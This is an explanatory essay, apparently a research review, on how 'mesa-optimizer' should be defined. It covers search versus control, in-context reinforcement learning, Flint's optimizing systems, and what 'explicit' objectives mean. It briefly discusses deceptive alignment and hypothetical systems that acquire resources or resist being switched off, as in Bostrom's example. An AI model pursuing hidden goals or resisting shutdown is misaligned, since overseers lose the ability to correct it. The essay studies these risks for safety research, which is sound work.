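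Demski agreed that a controller without internal selection seems more likely to behave incoherently off-distribution. But he pointed to controllers like the missile, which have a model of the world and an objective but use formulas to calculate their actions. These can be simple, so a training process biased toward simplicity might find them. Hubinger and colleagues had thought a penalty on running time might discourage search, but it wouldn't discourage these controllers, because they do very little computation.

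The 2019 author answered that formulas probably stop being enough as tasks get harder. The author would be "somewhat surprised" if the best policy for a rocket that had to identify a good target for itself and evade countermeasures involved no search. The evidence available in 2019 didn't clearly support this. AlphaStar did well at StarCraft II and OpenAI Five did well at Dota 2, both complex video games, without search built into their designs. They might have learned to search internally, but the author doubted it.

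Another commenter thought that Demski had the relationship between search and control backwards. When a hot tub must be heated from 60°F to 102°F, no sequence of switching the heater on and off beats leaving it on until the water is warm enough. In the commenter's view, engineers search until they work out how their actions affect the result, then use a controller. Demski replied that search can work best when everything is known. Chess has fixed rules, no chance and no hidden information, and chess programs still search. Both examples seem right, and they suggest that the need for search depends on whether anyone has found a shortcut for the problem. Learning such a shortcut might make a network more capable and also stop it from being a mesa-optimizer.

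### Searching a model and steering the world

A chess program fits both of Demski's categories, control and selection. In the game it is a controller, because it can't take back a move and each move changes the position it will face next. To choose a move, it runs a selection process that tries many moves on an internal board and evaluates each one independently. Demski wrote that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

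A selector can also contain a controller. A search algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next, and each decision matters more when it can run only a few evaluations. Some algorithms therefore build a model of how good the untested options are likely to be and use it to plan their next tests. The part that plans the tests is a controller, and it may itself contain another selector.

A controller that contains a search can succeed as a selector, by finding options that score well in its model of the world, and still fail as a controller if its actions don't work in the world itself. Demski compared this to the difference between a map and a territory. Suppose a robot uses breadth-first search to find the only way out of the maze on its map. If somebody has loaded the map of a different maze, the robot has still succeeded as a selector, but its route is no more likely than a random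 one to lead out of the maze it is in.

A commenter proposed that every system that searches internally also optimizes something externally. Another replied that this fails when the system's model is wrong, since it can search for excellent plans and "not successfully optimize anything in its environment". The first commenter answered that the search at least pushes the computer's own memory toward a particular result, and the two agreed that this changes where one draws the boundary of the system. That answer does little to address concerns about what an AI system will do to the world.

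Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had made the same distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). In one sense, an optimizer is a system that solves a computational optimization problem. For example, a linear program solver can find how many tables and chairs a furniture maker with limited wood and labor should build for the most profit, provided that profit and materials both rise in proportion to the number of pieces. In the other sense, an optimizer is a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as humans do.

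Skalse argued that a system can run an internal optimization algorithm without steering its environment, and can steer without running one. There is no reason to expect a linear-program solver connected to a video game to push the game toward any particular outcome. A simple tabular agent, which stores a value for each action in each situation, would learn to push the game toward high reward without running any internal optimization algorithm. The 2019 definition therefore includes the solver and excludes the tabular agent.

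Skalse objected to an argument that moves from one sense to the other without explanation. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes software that searches for the solution to a problem and might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse saw no reason why a more powerful solver would start to do this. He compared a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to prevent people from switching it off. The second isn't simply a stronger version of the first, which might even be the better solver.

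Some commenters thought the separation was too clean. One argued that a solver is a physical machine that rearranges its own memory, so every optimizer of the first kind is also one of the second. Skalse had anticipated this with the example of the two computers, which are both physical machines, though only one resists being switched off. A more specific worry was that a program looking for the fastest way to get an answer might consider running other programs, including some that could get the answer sooner by obtaining extra hardware over the internet. Skalse replied that this depends on how the system is designed, which seems right. A linear-program solver that chooses how many tables and chairs to make doesn't have connecting to the internet among its options.

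Another commenter observed that gradient descent can supply the step Skalse found missing by modifying a solver from outside until it acts on the world, even if the solver does not make that change itself. This commenter thought that deceptive alignment probably requires an optimizer in Skalse's second sense, while pseudo-alignment requires only one in the first sense, because any search can have the wrong objective. Demski said he was fairly sure that Skalse's distinction was the same as his own, though perhaps more focused.

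### Mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers

Demski began applying the distinction to trained models in 2020 and settled on definitions in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). A mesa-searcher, which is roughly what the 2019 paper calls a mesa-optimizer, uses an internal optimization algorithm, such as planning, to help it achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is a model with any strategy that effectively steers toward an objective. The term covers mesa-searchers, models that work like thermostats, and models that have simply memorized effective actions. Demski proposed that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" would include all mesa-controllers.

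Demski's main argument was that if a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective, "they're equally concerning", since the consequences are the same. Some people thought controllers without search were less of a worry. He answered that this would only make them easier to guard against, and that they would still be part of the problem. He also thought "search" was too ambiguous to separate the two sharply, since methods range from brute force to lookup tables, with many steps in between.

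It is less obvious how training would produce a dangerous model that doesn't search. A searcher with the wrong objective can work out new ways to achieve it. A network that doesn't search would need to have memorized effective strategies, and there is no apparent reason for training to produce these for something the network was never trained to do. Demski replied that real networks compress what they learn, so even one that doesn't search will have strategies that generalize beyond the training examples, possibly in the wrong way. Such a network might also store knowledge of its goal separately from knowledge of the world and combine the two by direct calculation. Training could then raise its score by improving its knowledge of the world while leaving a wrong goal in place. Demski regarded this as a critical ingredient of deception, and it doesn't require the model to compare plans.

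The argument from equal effectiveness is hard to dispute if the two models do the same thing in every situation they will ever meet. But two models that match in training may differ later, when the searcher finds new plans and the memorized actions no longer apply. Whether a model searches would then be useful evidence about how dangerous it might become. This is a reason to study search, but it doesn't justify excluding a controller from the definition once it has turned out to work just as well.

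Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that he couldn't see what wouldn't count as a mesa-controller. Any highly competent policy steers effectively toward something, so the term seemed to mean only "capable". Ngo preferred to say "competent policy" and specify whether the policy used search, learning, both or neither. He then became less sure that "mesa-optimization" was useful either, because he couldn't say what the realistic alternative to it was. He asked whether it would still make sense to call a policy a mesa-optimizer if training updated it every minute.

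Demski accepted that his definition was too broad and added the condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. A myopic system produces each output without regard to its effects. A myopic question-answering system could be highly competent, and even misaligned, without systematically steering the world in any direction. But a system that chose today's answers so that people would ask easier questions tomorrow would be steering. Demski said that "totally myopic" could have several reasonable definitions and that he wasn't sure which he wanted.

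Choosing a definition of "myopic" is difficult. A thermostat switches the heating on because the room is cold now, and it needn't predict the temperature in ten minutes. If being myopic means not considering later effects, the thermostat is myopic, and the condition excludes Demski's original example of a controller. If it means having no systematic later effects, the thermostat isn't myopic and meets the condition, but a question-answering system might meet it too if its answers happen to make people ask for more.

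Demski also mentioned a suggestion by the researcher Adam Shimi to think of inner optimizers as goal-directed systems. More than a year after writing his overview of the 2019 paper, Mikulik had similarly said he was increasingly convinced that "mesa-optimisation" was the wrong name for the paper's main idea, and that he would probably have chosen "learned goal-directedness".

### Networks that adapt with their weights frozen

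Demski's 2020 discussion grew out of a dispute about an experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose network the 2019 paper had called one of the closest things to a mesa-optimizer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, on a long series of bandit problems. Each episode was a new problem, and the network didn't know which option gave the most reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights, and the network still improved during each new episode. A forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms* (2020), presented this as a learning algorithm that had arisen inside another. Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, was one of the researchers.

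Rohin Shah replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If an agent can't see which slot machine is best, any good policy has to try them and keep track of the results. He saw this as no different from a DQN using the ball's position to choose its next move in the video game Pong. He didn't object to saying that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating the result as news. He thought it provided almost no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

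Nevan Wichers suggested that the network might have been following a rule under which it picks the option that gave the best rewards over the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. An agent with this rule adapts to every new problem without predicting the results of its actions or planning.

The post's author replied that researchers at OpenAI had trained a similar network to escape mazes, and that it was hard to imagine it doing this quickly and reliably without something describable as search. But a robot can physically search a maze while its program compares no options, as the wall-follower does. The author admitted to seeing search almost everywhere. Shah answered that under such a broad view, any generally intelligent policy trained by deep reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer by definition. No experiment could then make mesa-optimization in such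 systems more or less likely.

Another commenter thought Wichers's rule was too crude, and that such networks learn to track exactly the information the best possible player would need. For two slot machines that either pay or don't, the number of wins and plays on each machine is enough. Suppose the left machine has paid 3 times out of 4 and the right one once out of 2. If every payout rate was equally likely at the start, the best estimate of a machine's rate is (wins + 1)/(plays + 2), which gives 4/6, or about 0.67, for the left and 2/4, or 0.5, for the right. If the left machine then fails to pay four times in a row, its estimate falls to 4/10, or 0.4, and the right one looks better. A network that held these numbers in its activations would switch machines without any change to its weights.

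*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) supports this account. It compares trained networks with ideal agents, which make the best possible use of each observation, on prediction and reinforcement-learning tasks with known ideal solutions. The networks' predictions and actions were "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal ones. Their internal states also represented the tasks similarly enough that the researchers could approximately simulate one kind of agent with the other. These results count against a crude rule like Wichers's, but they aren't evidence of search. Adding one to a tally doesn't involve comparing options, and picking the higher of two estimates is a borderline case, as it is for an ordinary DQN.

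Mikulik asked people to stop using the word "learning" in this discussion, or to reserve it for changes to a model's weights. He thought that networks adapt through their activations because gradient descent is a poor way to keep track of information within an episode. Gradient descent can change the weights only in small increments, while a recurrent network can update its running totals in any way. At first he couldn't see how anything worth calling learning could happen within a single step. He partly conceded the point when Hubinger brought up language models, which must infer from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that a model that read some new mathematical definitions and then produced original proofs would have learned in the everyday sense, though it might still not contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

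Demski had first called the experiment significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common, but after Shah's criticism he considered it only a small amount of evidence. He came to see a spectrum between learning a task and learning how to learn, with Shah's Pong player near one end. He cared about how far training limits a model's behavior. A model that only recognizes which familiar task it faces will probably do something it did in training, while one that can learn new tasks has more room to pursue an unintended goal competently. On this view, the more generally a model can adapt, the greater the worry, even if the model doesn't search.

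Researchers now call the phenomenon in-context reinforcement learning. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes two ways of producing it. Some networks learn to imitate the records of a known reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it is less surprising if they behave like one. Others learn only to act well or to predict rewards accurately, yet can still behave like a reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the "only plausible explanation" for continued improvement on an unfamiliar task is that the frozen network runs some reinforcement-learning process as it computes its output. This claim goes further than Shah's, but such a process could still be a tally of wins and plays.

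*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, also warns against dismissing these networks as fixed imitators. It proposes testing whether a policy does better when its context contains better current evidence, and focuses on cases where old evidence has become wrong. If the two slot machines swapped payouts halfway through an episode, a network that weighted every past play equally would keep choosing the wrong one for some time.

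The answer may differ between kinds of network. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines language models that receive a plain written record of their earlier attempts and the reward for each. It finds that they use the record in a way closer to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, than to reinforcement learning. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) looked inside a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on planning tasks inspired by experiments with rodents. The transformer saved the results of intermediate computations while it explored and retrieved them when it had to decide. This differs from both textbook strategies, which are planning with a model of the environment and relying on stored estimates of value. It is unclear whether such a network, which does part of its planning before it has any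 choice to make, meets the 2019 definition.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined optimization by what happens in the world, without reference to an algorithm. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what it acts on, so Flint's example of a building project includes the workers, the bricks and the site. If somebody removes a wall at night, the workers rebuild it the next day.

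Flint's worked case is a program that calculates the square root of two by gradient descent. It keeps a current estimate x and tries to minimize

f(x) = (x² − 2)²,

which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the program moves x up to 1.004. It repeats this until the slope is almost zero, at about 1.4142. Now suppose that somebody overwrites x with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next step takes x down to 2.916, and the program carries on to the same answer as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

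The target here is a single value, and the basin is the range of starting estimates that lead to it. That range is smaller than Flint described, since he included every number the computer can store. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, a start at 0 stays there because the slope is zero, and from a start at 23 each step overshoots by more than the last. But Flint stressed that every basin has an edge, and this basin is still far larger than its target.

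By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, because it recovers from a push but can't get past a barrier. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A tree is an optimizing system, because it keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The definition therefore includes plants, which the 2019 paper excludes.

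Filan's bottle cap fails Flint's test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A person working to make money, taken together with the economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But Flint thought that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion that Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, but it is a difficulty for AI safety, where people want to know whether the danger comes from a particular trained network. Flint could say only that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, divide more cleanly than others, such as a tree, into an engine that does the optimizing and an object being optimized.

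Flint's definition and the 2019 one can classify robots in the same maze in opposite ways. If somebody moves the wall-following robot, which does no planning, to another corridor along the same wall partway through, it still gets out, so by Flint's definition the robot and the maze form an optimizing system. The robot with the breadth-first search plans its whole route before it moves, so after the same interference it makes its remaining turns from the wrong place and probably ends up at a dead end. It would need to check its position and plan again to be as robust as the wall-following robot.

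Some optimization doesn't move toward a target step by step. A commenter on Demski's essay gave the example of a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra. For (x − 3)², it computes the slope, 2(x − 3), sets this to zero and returns 3. It has no current estimate that anyone could disturb. Another commenter asked how much smaller than the basin the target has to be, and whether excluding a single configuration would be enough.

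A later review of Flint's essay raised a more serious objection, that its definition omits learning. The reviewer pointed out that the definition is close to the standard mathematical idea of an attractor. A ball can only roll down the valley where somebody has put it, but an agent can steer toward a result in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Unless the definition requires learning, the reviewer wrote, the study of dangerous optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies. The bandit-playing networks may not search, but they can find the better machine in a problem they have never met. A thermostat has no such ability, and neither Flint's definition nor the 2019 one makes this distinction.

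## The objection that "search" and "explicit" have no sharp meaning

The 2019 paper defines neither "searching" nor "explicitly represented", so the disputes over humans and guided missiles depended on what people took those words to mean. If the words have no sharp meaning, some of those disputes may have no answer. The problem of finding the x that minimizes x² − bx, for a given number b, shows the difficulty.

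### Four programs that return 3

For b = 6 the answer is 3, where x² − 6x equals −9. At least four quite different programs can find it.

One program tries every whole number from 0 to 6 and returns the one with the lowest score. The scores are 0, −5, −8, −9, −8, −5 and 0, so it returns 3.

Another uses Newton's method, which starts from any guess and corrects it. The correction uses the slope of the curve, 2x − b, and the rate at which the slope changes, which is always 2 on this curve:

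new x = x − (2x − b)/2

From a guess of 10, the slope is 14, and subtracting half the slope gives 10 − 7 = 3. From a guess of −100, the slope is −206, and the same step gives −100 + 103 = 3. One step is enough from any starting guess because the x's cancel and leave b/2.

A third program contains only the formula b/2. The fourth is a lookup table that lists 3 as the output for 6.

The program that tries seven numbers is clearly an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because it scores each option using an objective, the line of code that calculates x² − 6x. The table is clearly not an optimizer. Even if somebody filled it in by running the first program, the search happened before the table existed, just as a designer's search happens before a bottle cap is made.

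Newton's method is harder to classify. It calculates only the slope of x² − bx, never the value, and the slope would be the same for x² − bx + 100. But gradient descent also moves by the slope alone, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer, so Newton's method presumably qualifies too. The formula doesn't seem to, since it contains no guess to improve and no slope. Yet simplifying the line of code for Newton's method with school algebra produces the formula. That edit would turn an optimizer into something else without changing the output for any b or any starting guess.

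The same thing happens with gradient descent. With a step size of 0.1 and a first guess of 10, it moves to 8.6, then 7.48, and takes 30 steps to get within 0.01 of the answer. With a step size of 0.5, its rule is x − 0.5(2x − b), which simplifies to b/2, as in Newton's method. Whether the program searches would then depend on a setting most people would consider a detail.

The formula doesn't reveal an objective either. Half of b is the x that minimizes x² − bx, but it is also the share that splits b most evenly between two people, and the half-price cost of a coat that normally sells for b. Nothing in the program makes one of these descriptions more correct than the others.

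One can object that the coincidence depends on an unusually easy curve. To minimize x⁴ − 4x, whose lowest point is at 1, Newton's method starting from 2 goes to about 1.417, 1.111, 1.011 and 1.000, which looks much more like searching. The formula b/2 would return 2, which is wrong. So Newton's method, unlike the formula, is a general procedure that happens to finish early on some problems. This difference is real, but it concerns what each would do with another curve. A person examining a trained network finds one particular computation and has to work out which general procedure, if any, it is an instance of.

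### Demski's scale

Abram Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a scale from pure search to pure memory, with Newton's method and calculus next to each other on it. The right-hand column below applies each step on the scale to the problem above.

| Step on Demski's scale | Version for x² − bx |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search over a large space | Score every number on a fine grid |
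| Heuristic search, which mixes brute force with smarter steps | Score a coarse grid, then a fine one near the best result |
| Methods that use the structure of the problem but still repeat a step, such as binary search or Newton's method | Correct a guess using the slope |
| Knowledge-based methods that go straight to the answer, such as calculus | Calculate b/2 |
| Methods with a little computation, such as decision trees | Ask whether b is above 4, then above 8, and return a stored answer |
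| Lookup tables | Read off the stored answer for b |

Demski asked where to draw the line and answered that no line was needed, because a definition could include every step. This fits his broader proposal to count any model that steers effectively toward an objective as a mesa-optimizer. But a definition that broad doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model works.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan wondered whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category, since penalizing slow models might rule out mesa-optimizers but leave lookup tables that behave exactly like them and are presumably just as dangerous. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce such a table, because it would have to store the results of a complicated search for every situation, including ones that never came up in training. Developers use neural networks instead of tables because networks learn fairly simple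 functions that carry over to new cases.

The bottom of the scale, where systems most clearly fail the 2019 definition, is therefore not a practical concern. The middle still is, and a network that compresses what it learns is most likely to be there. Hubinger also mentioned memoization, a common programming technique that puts a single program at both ends of the scale. A memoized program may search for an answer the first time somebody asks for it, but it stores the result and looks it up from then on.

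### A loose reading and a strict one

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) applied the same kind of objection to real networks in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. They pointed out that the 2019 definition, read loosely, covers far too much. Sparse linear regression, for example, is a standard statistical method for predicting a quantity from a few of the many variables available. One could argue that it searches, because fitting it means finding the coefficients that do best on a score.

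The attention layers in a transformer might also meet the definition. For each word it processes, an attention layer scores the available words for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. If three words score 3, 0 and 0, the first gets about 91 percent of the weight. The layer therefore has options, scores and a kind of selection. Hobbhahn and Peigné thought this was an unhelpful way to look at transformers but conceded that attention might technically satisfy the definition. If it does, a transformer with random weights is an optimizer before any training.

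On a strict reading, the definition covers very little. A breadth-first search of a maze runs until it finds the exit, so a harder maze takes more rounds. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same number of steps for every input. Hobbhahn and Peigné considered it very likely that transformers can't run a tree search of variable length or a procedure that calls itself repeatedly. If only such procedures count as search, a single pass through a transformer can't contain a search.

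The 2019 paper's own example, TreeQN, counts against that strict reading. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer even though it builds its tree to a fixed depth of two or three moves, however hard the position. So a limit on the number of steps can't by itself disqualify a system. But TreeQN uses the same small transition function at every branch, and an ordinary transformer has no such part to reuse within a forward pass.

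Hobbhahn and Peigné concluded that asking whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization is not meaningful. They wanted to know whether a model can do the kind that leads to catastrophe, and they thought the ability to make long-term plans mattered most. They imagined a range of systems, from a language model that reasons step by step in text, to one that also keeps notes in some form of memory, to an AI that simulates large parts of the world and picks the action with the best simulated result.

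This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but it doesn't clarify "search". A route planner searches and is harmless, and a model could in principle carry out a harmful long-term plan it had memorized, without searching. The range also moves most of the searching out of the single pass and into text, where the number of layers no longer limits it.

### The one-second grandmaster

Hobbhahn and Peigné expected networks to use a complicated stack of heuristics mixed with fragments of search inside a single pass, rather than a "clean" algorithm. By "clean" they meant easy to write as a short program, or applying the same simple step again and again. A network of the kind they expected resembles a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of possibilities and relies on heuristics developed over years of doing so more slowly. With a little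 more time, the player might look a few moves ahead along some lines, skip steps in a familiar position and ignore most alternatives without considering them.

Their main reason was that a transformer has limited room for repeated steps. It can't send information back to an earlier layer within a pass, so if it needs a step ten times, it must learn ten separate copies. Using those layers for heuristics would probably give better results than using them for a few rounds of search. They also noted that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, still plays very well without its tree search, when the network chooses moves directly. They didn't treat this as evidence of mesa-optimization, since the network might be simulating moves or might have heuristics that approximate the results of doing so.

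Hobbhahn and Peigné had also argued that networks can perform many computations at once by storing them on top of one another in the same neurons. A commenter used this to object to the argument about space, saying that a network with that much room could fit a copy of a search step in every layer, especially if the step were useful for many tasks. The reply, given with a good deal of uncertainty, was that the copies would probably still be a poor use of space.

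The pair then made testable predictions. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which items have weights and values, and the task is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and there are three items: A (weight 2, value 3), B (weight 3, value 4) and C (weight 4, value 6). A simple heuristic is to take the most valuable item that fits. This selects C, worth 6, and leaves no room for another item. The best choice is A and B, worth 7 together.

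Dynamic programming, the standard exact method, considers one item at a time and records the best value for every weight limit up to 5. With only A available, the best value is 3 for any limit of 2 or more. When B is also available and the limit is 5, leaving B out gives a value of 3. Including B uses 3 units of weight and leaves 2, for which the best recorded value is 3, so the total is 7. The same calculation for C gives 6, so the best value remains 7.

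Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that a network trained on small knapsack problems would learn heuristics that share some features with dynamic programming and with the recursive solution, which tries including and excluding each item, but would not rediscover either procedure. They predicted the same for networks trained to solve mazes or play chess. Other researchers have since studied the internals of such networks. Hobbhahn and Peigné also expected a general model such as GPT-3 to use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one tree-search algorithm could handle both games.

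A commenter expected a network to learn dynamic programming if it had more layers than the largest weight in the problem, and perhaps an approximate version otherwise. The writer replied that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

These predictions are more useful than most of the debate because they concern particular algorithms that researchers can look for. But they don't fully remove the ambiguity that prompted them. Suppose a chess network looks two moves ahead on a few promising lines. One person could call this a fragment of search among heuristics, and another could call it a search with good pruning, like that of conventional chess programs. Even whether dynamic programming counts as search is debatable, since it compares partial packings and never lists the complete ones.

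Hobbhahn and Peigné also changed the term's meaning. They wrote that current transformers already do mesa-optimization, GPT-3 a bit more than GPT-2 and GPT-4 more still. But they wrote that a grandmaster given only one second is not optimizing at that moment, and that they think of networks in roughly this way. Under the 2019 definition, a system, such as a plant, that has only heuristics from an earlier search isn't an optimizer, however good the heuristics are.

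### How compression hides a search

The one-second grandmaster may not be searching, but even when a slower player is, the search could be very hard to detect. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains that this is because scoring candidates one by one is only one source of a search's bits of optimization power.

A better description of the problem can also make good options easier to find. Master chess players remember a common arrangement of pawns as a single unit rather than pawn by pawn. This helps them with positions from real games, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are scattered at random. Their way of seeing the board leaves out most possible arrangements that never arise, so good moves make up a larger share of those they still have to consider.

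Suppose a network solving the earlier maze, with its ten junctions and 1,024 routes, has learned that the first four junctions form a familiar block with one way through, and that the next four do too. Only two junctions are left, so the network compares four options. Of the 10 bits needed to find the exit, 8 came from recognizing the blocks and 2 from comparing the options. A researcher who looked inside the network for lists of ten turns, each with a score, would not find them. The network would hold four patterns of activity, each of which stands for a route only in combination with what the network knows about the blocks. NicholasKees and janus added that the more a system compresses its representations, the harder they should be to tell from noise.

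Matthew Barnett, who argued that people mostly don't optimize, hadn't counted this narrowing of options as search, but NicholasKees and janus did. Both accounts can be true of the same brain, even though one implies that it is mostly searching and the other implies that it isn't.

A search may also consider candidates that aren't solutions. A chess player can look for threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them, and a traveler planning a long trip can decide to fly before considering anything else. Such constraints divide a large problem into smaller ones. An observer who looked only for complete plans inside the system would miss the search, since most of the work would concern threats or flights.

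This makes negative results hard to interpret. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read some feature, such as whether the king is safe, from a network's internal activity. If a probe for candidate moves finds nothing, the network might not be evaluating candidates, or it might be representing them in a form the probe can't read. Positive results can also mislead. A probe for king safety might be detecting how many pieces are left on the board, because the two tend to go together.

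NicholasKees and janus admitted that "we don't even know what 'search' is", but they saw an advantage in the 2019 wording because at least some algorithms unambiguously fit it. Alex Flint instead defined optimization, for physical systems, as narrowing many starting points down to a small target. That definition is too broad when applied to computation inside a network. It would cover an image classifier, which takes a huge variety of pictures and narrows each one, layer by layer, to a single label, even though hardly anyone worries about image classifiers doing this.

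### Three meanings of "explicit"

The requirement that a system explicitly represent its objective raises a separate difficulty, because a system could clearly be comparing options even if its criterion for comparing them were hard to find. In the comments under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Wei Dai and Barnett considered at least three meanings of "explicit".

The narrowest meaning of "explicit" is that the system contains the objective in symbols, as the program that tries seven numbers contains x² − 6x. Dai asked whether Barnett meant this, and if so, why the lack of such symbols should disqualify humans. That requirement would also disqualify every trained network, since networks consist of weights.

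Even where symbols exist, their names can mislead. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" is supposed to maximize it. But the programmer mistakenly used a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of "my_utility". A tool that showed researchers the labels inside a model, but not what the labeled parts did, could mislead them in the same way.

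Barnett preferred a second meaning, that somebody could extract the information easily. This is useful because it identifies the systems whose objectives researchers could hope to read and check. But it also depends on the examiner's skill, so a network might become an optimizer when somebody publishes a better tool, without any change to the network's weights.

The broadest meaning of "explicit" is that the objective is somewhere in the weights or the connections between neurons. Dai thought this was enough. He argued that if people's choices continually retrain their heuristics, the selection stage is the most important part, even when heuristics guide most immediate behavior. Barnett granted that comparing things by a criterion held in a neural network is "a bit like" having an objective function, but he wouldn't call it explicit and said he was only applying the definition as written.

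The broadest meaning of "explicit" covers too many systems unless some further condition is added, because anything shaped by training carries some trace of the objective it was trained on. For example, a mathematician who knows that the formula b/2 came from a minimization problem can work backward to x² − bx, and could do the same from a long enough lookup table.

On AXRP, Hubinger took the objective to be whatever criterion selects among the options, a reading that falls between Barnett's and Dai's. On this reading, the maze program's objective is to find a short path, regardless of the labels, and the formula b/2 has no objective because it selects nothing. A person comparing ways to pay off a debt has an objective, at least during the comparison, even if no neuroscientist could locate it. This seems the best reading of the 2019 paper, and it matches the paper's definition of a mesa-objective.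 But it means that "explicit" adds almost nothing to "search" and no longer implies that anyone will be able to find the objective and check it.

Filan then objected that most optimizers are imperfect, so what they achieve differs from what they were meant to achieve. It seemed to him that one must either trust the label or take the objective to be whatever the system in fact optimized, which would make the definition behavioral again. Hubinger replied that he was looking for good descriptions of a model's mechanism, and that many models have no coherent objective or search process to describe. That is a reasonable limit on the definition's scope, but it gives no procedure for deciding which models fall outside it.

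In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski gave a reason to keep some requirement about objectives even if its wording is unclear. He observed that if a model has merely learned one bad rule, there is little reason to expect its other mistakes to push toward the same outcome. A delivery robot that wrongly cuts across lawns might also wrongly wait at green lights, and these errors serve no common goal. If the robot has instead compressed its strategies around a goal such as arriving early, its errors in unfamiliar streets should all tend to save time. Demski didn't consider this enough reason to replace his broader definition, but he thought explicit representation might turn out to be the property that researchers can base a theory on.

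### Being an optimizer or containing one

Suppose a poker program predicts its opponent's bet by searching for the one that would win the opponent the most money. It then follows a fixed rule, folding if the predicted bet is above $100 and staying in otherwise. The program runs a complete search with a clear objective, but the objective is the opponent's, and the search doesn't choose the program's own action.

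The poker program seems to be an optimizer under the wording of the 2019 definition, since it searches internally for strategies that score high on a function represented inside it. But it doesn't seem to have a mesa-objective as the paper defines the term, because it chooses between its possible outputs by a fixed rule. Saying that it has no mesa-objective makes more sense for inner alignment, since comparing its model of the opponent's greed with the objective it was trained on would tell us little about its safety.

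Hubinger and colleagues meant "mesa-optimizer" to describe a whole network, not a small agent inside it, but that leaves open what else the network may contain. If "search" were read loosely and one searching part were enough to make the whole network an optimizer, a single attention layer would make any language model an optimizer. It is more plausible to require that the search substantially influence what the system does. The poker program shows that the system must also act on an option because it scored well. But a model that contains an optimizer may need little change to become one if, as the 2019 paper suggested, it can reuse the machinery with which it predicts others.

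A search can influence what a system does later. Filan asked on AXRP whether someone who makes a plan at the start of the year is still an optimizer while carrying it out. He also asked whether playing a game of Go as part of the plan would make that person a "mesa-mesa-optimizer", and Hubinger guessed that it would not. A person who uses the same mental machinery to plan the year and to choose a move is one optimizer working on different things at different times. A second level would require the person to search over possible optimizers and select one. On this view, the memoizing program is still an optimizer on Tuesday, when it only looks up an answer, because it did the search that produced the answer.

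How small a part search can play in an optimizer depends on how one measures it. The prisoner Bob spends hardly any of his time planning, yet the architect would be foolish to ignore him. One could instead measure the share of optimization power that comes from search. In the earlier example with f(x) = x², that share was tiny with 10 tasks and 100 percent with 200. The word "optimizer" would apply equally to both networks despite this difference.

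### Vague boundaries and shifting meanings

The lack of a sharp boundary isn't a serious problem in itself, because words like "heap" and "bald" are useful without one. Hubinger already treated the definition as a matter of degree on AXRP. He guessed that OpenAI Five, the program that plays Dota 2, was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" with perhaps a little search. It clearly behaved as if it wanted to win, but he doubted that it had a coherent objective inside. He also called the thermostat an edge case, even for having a behavioral objective.

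There are also clear cases at both ends. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to explore promising lines of play, is search by any account, and a bottle cap does no searching. But the clearest positive cases are programs that people wrote by hand, and the clearest negative ones are bottle caps and lookup tables. The networks that the definition is supposed to classify are mostly somewhere in between, so two researchers could agree on all the hand-written programs and still disagree about trained models.

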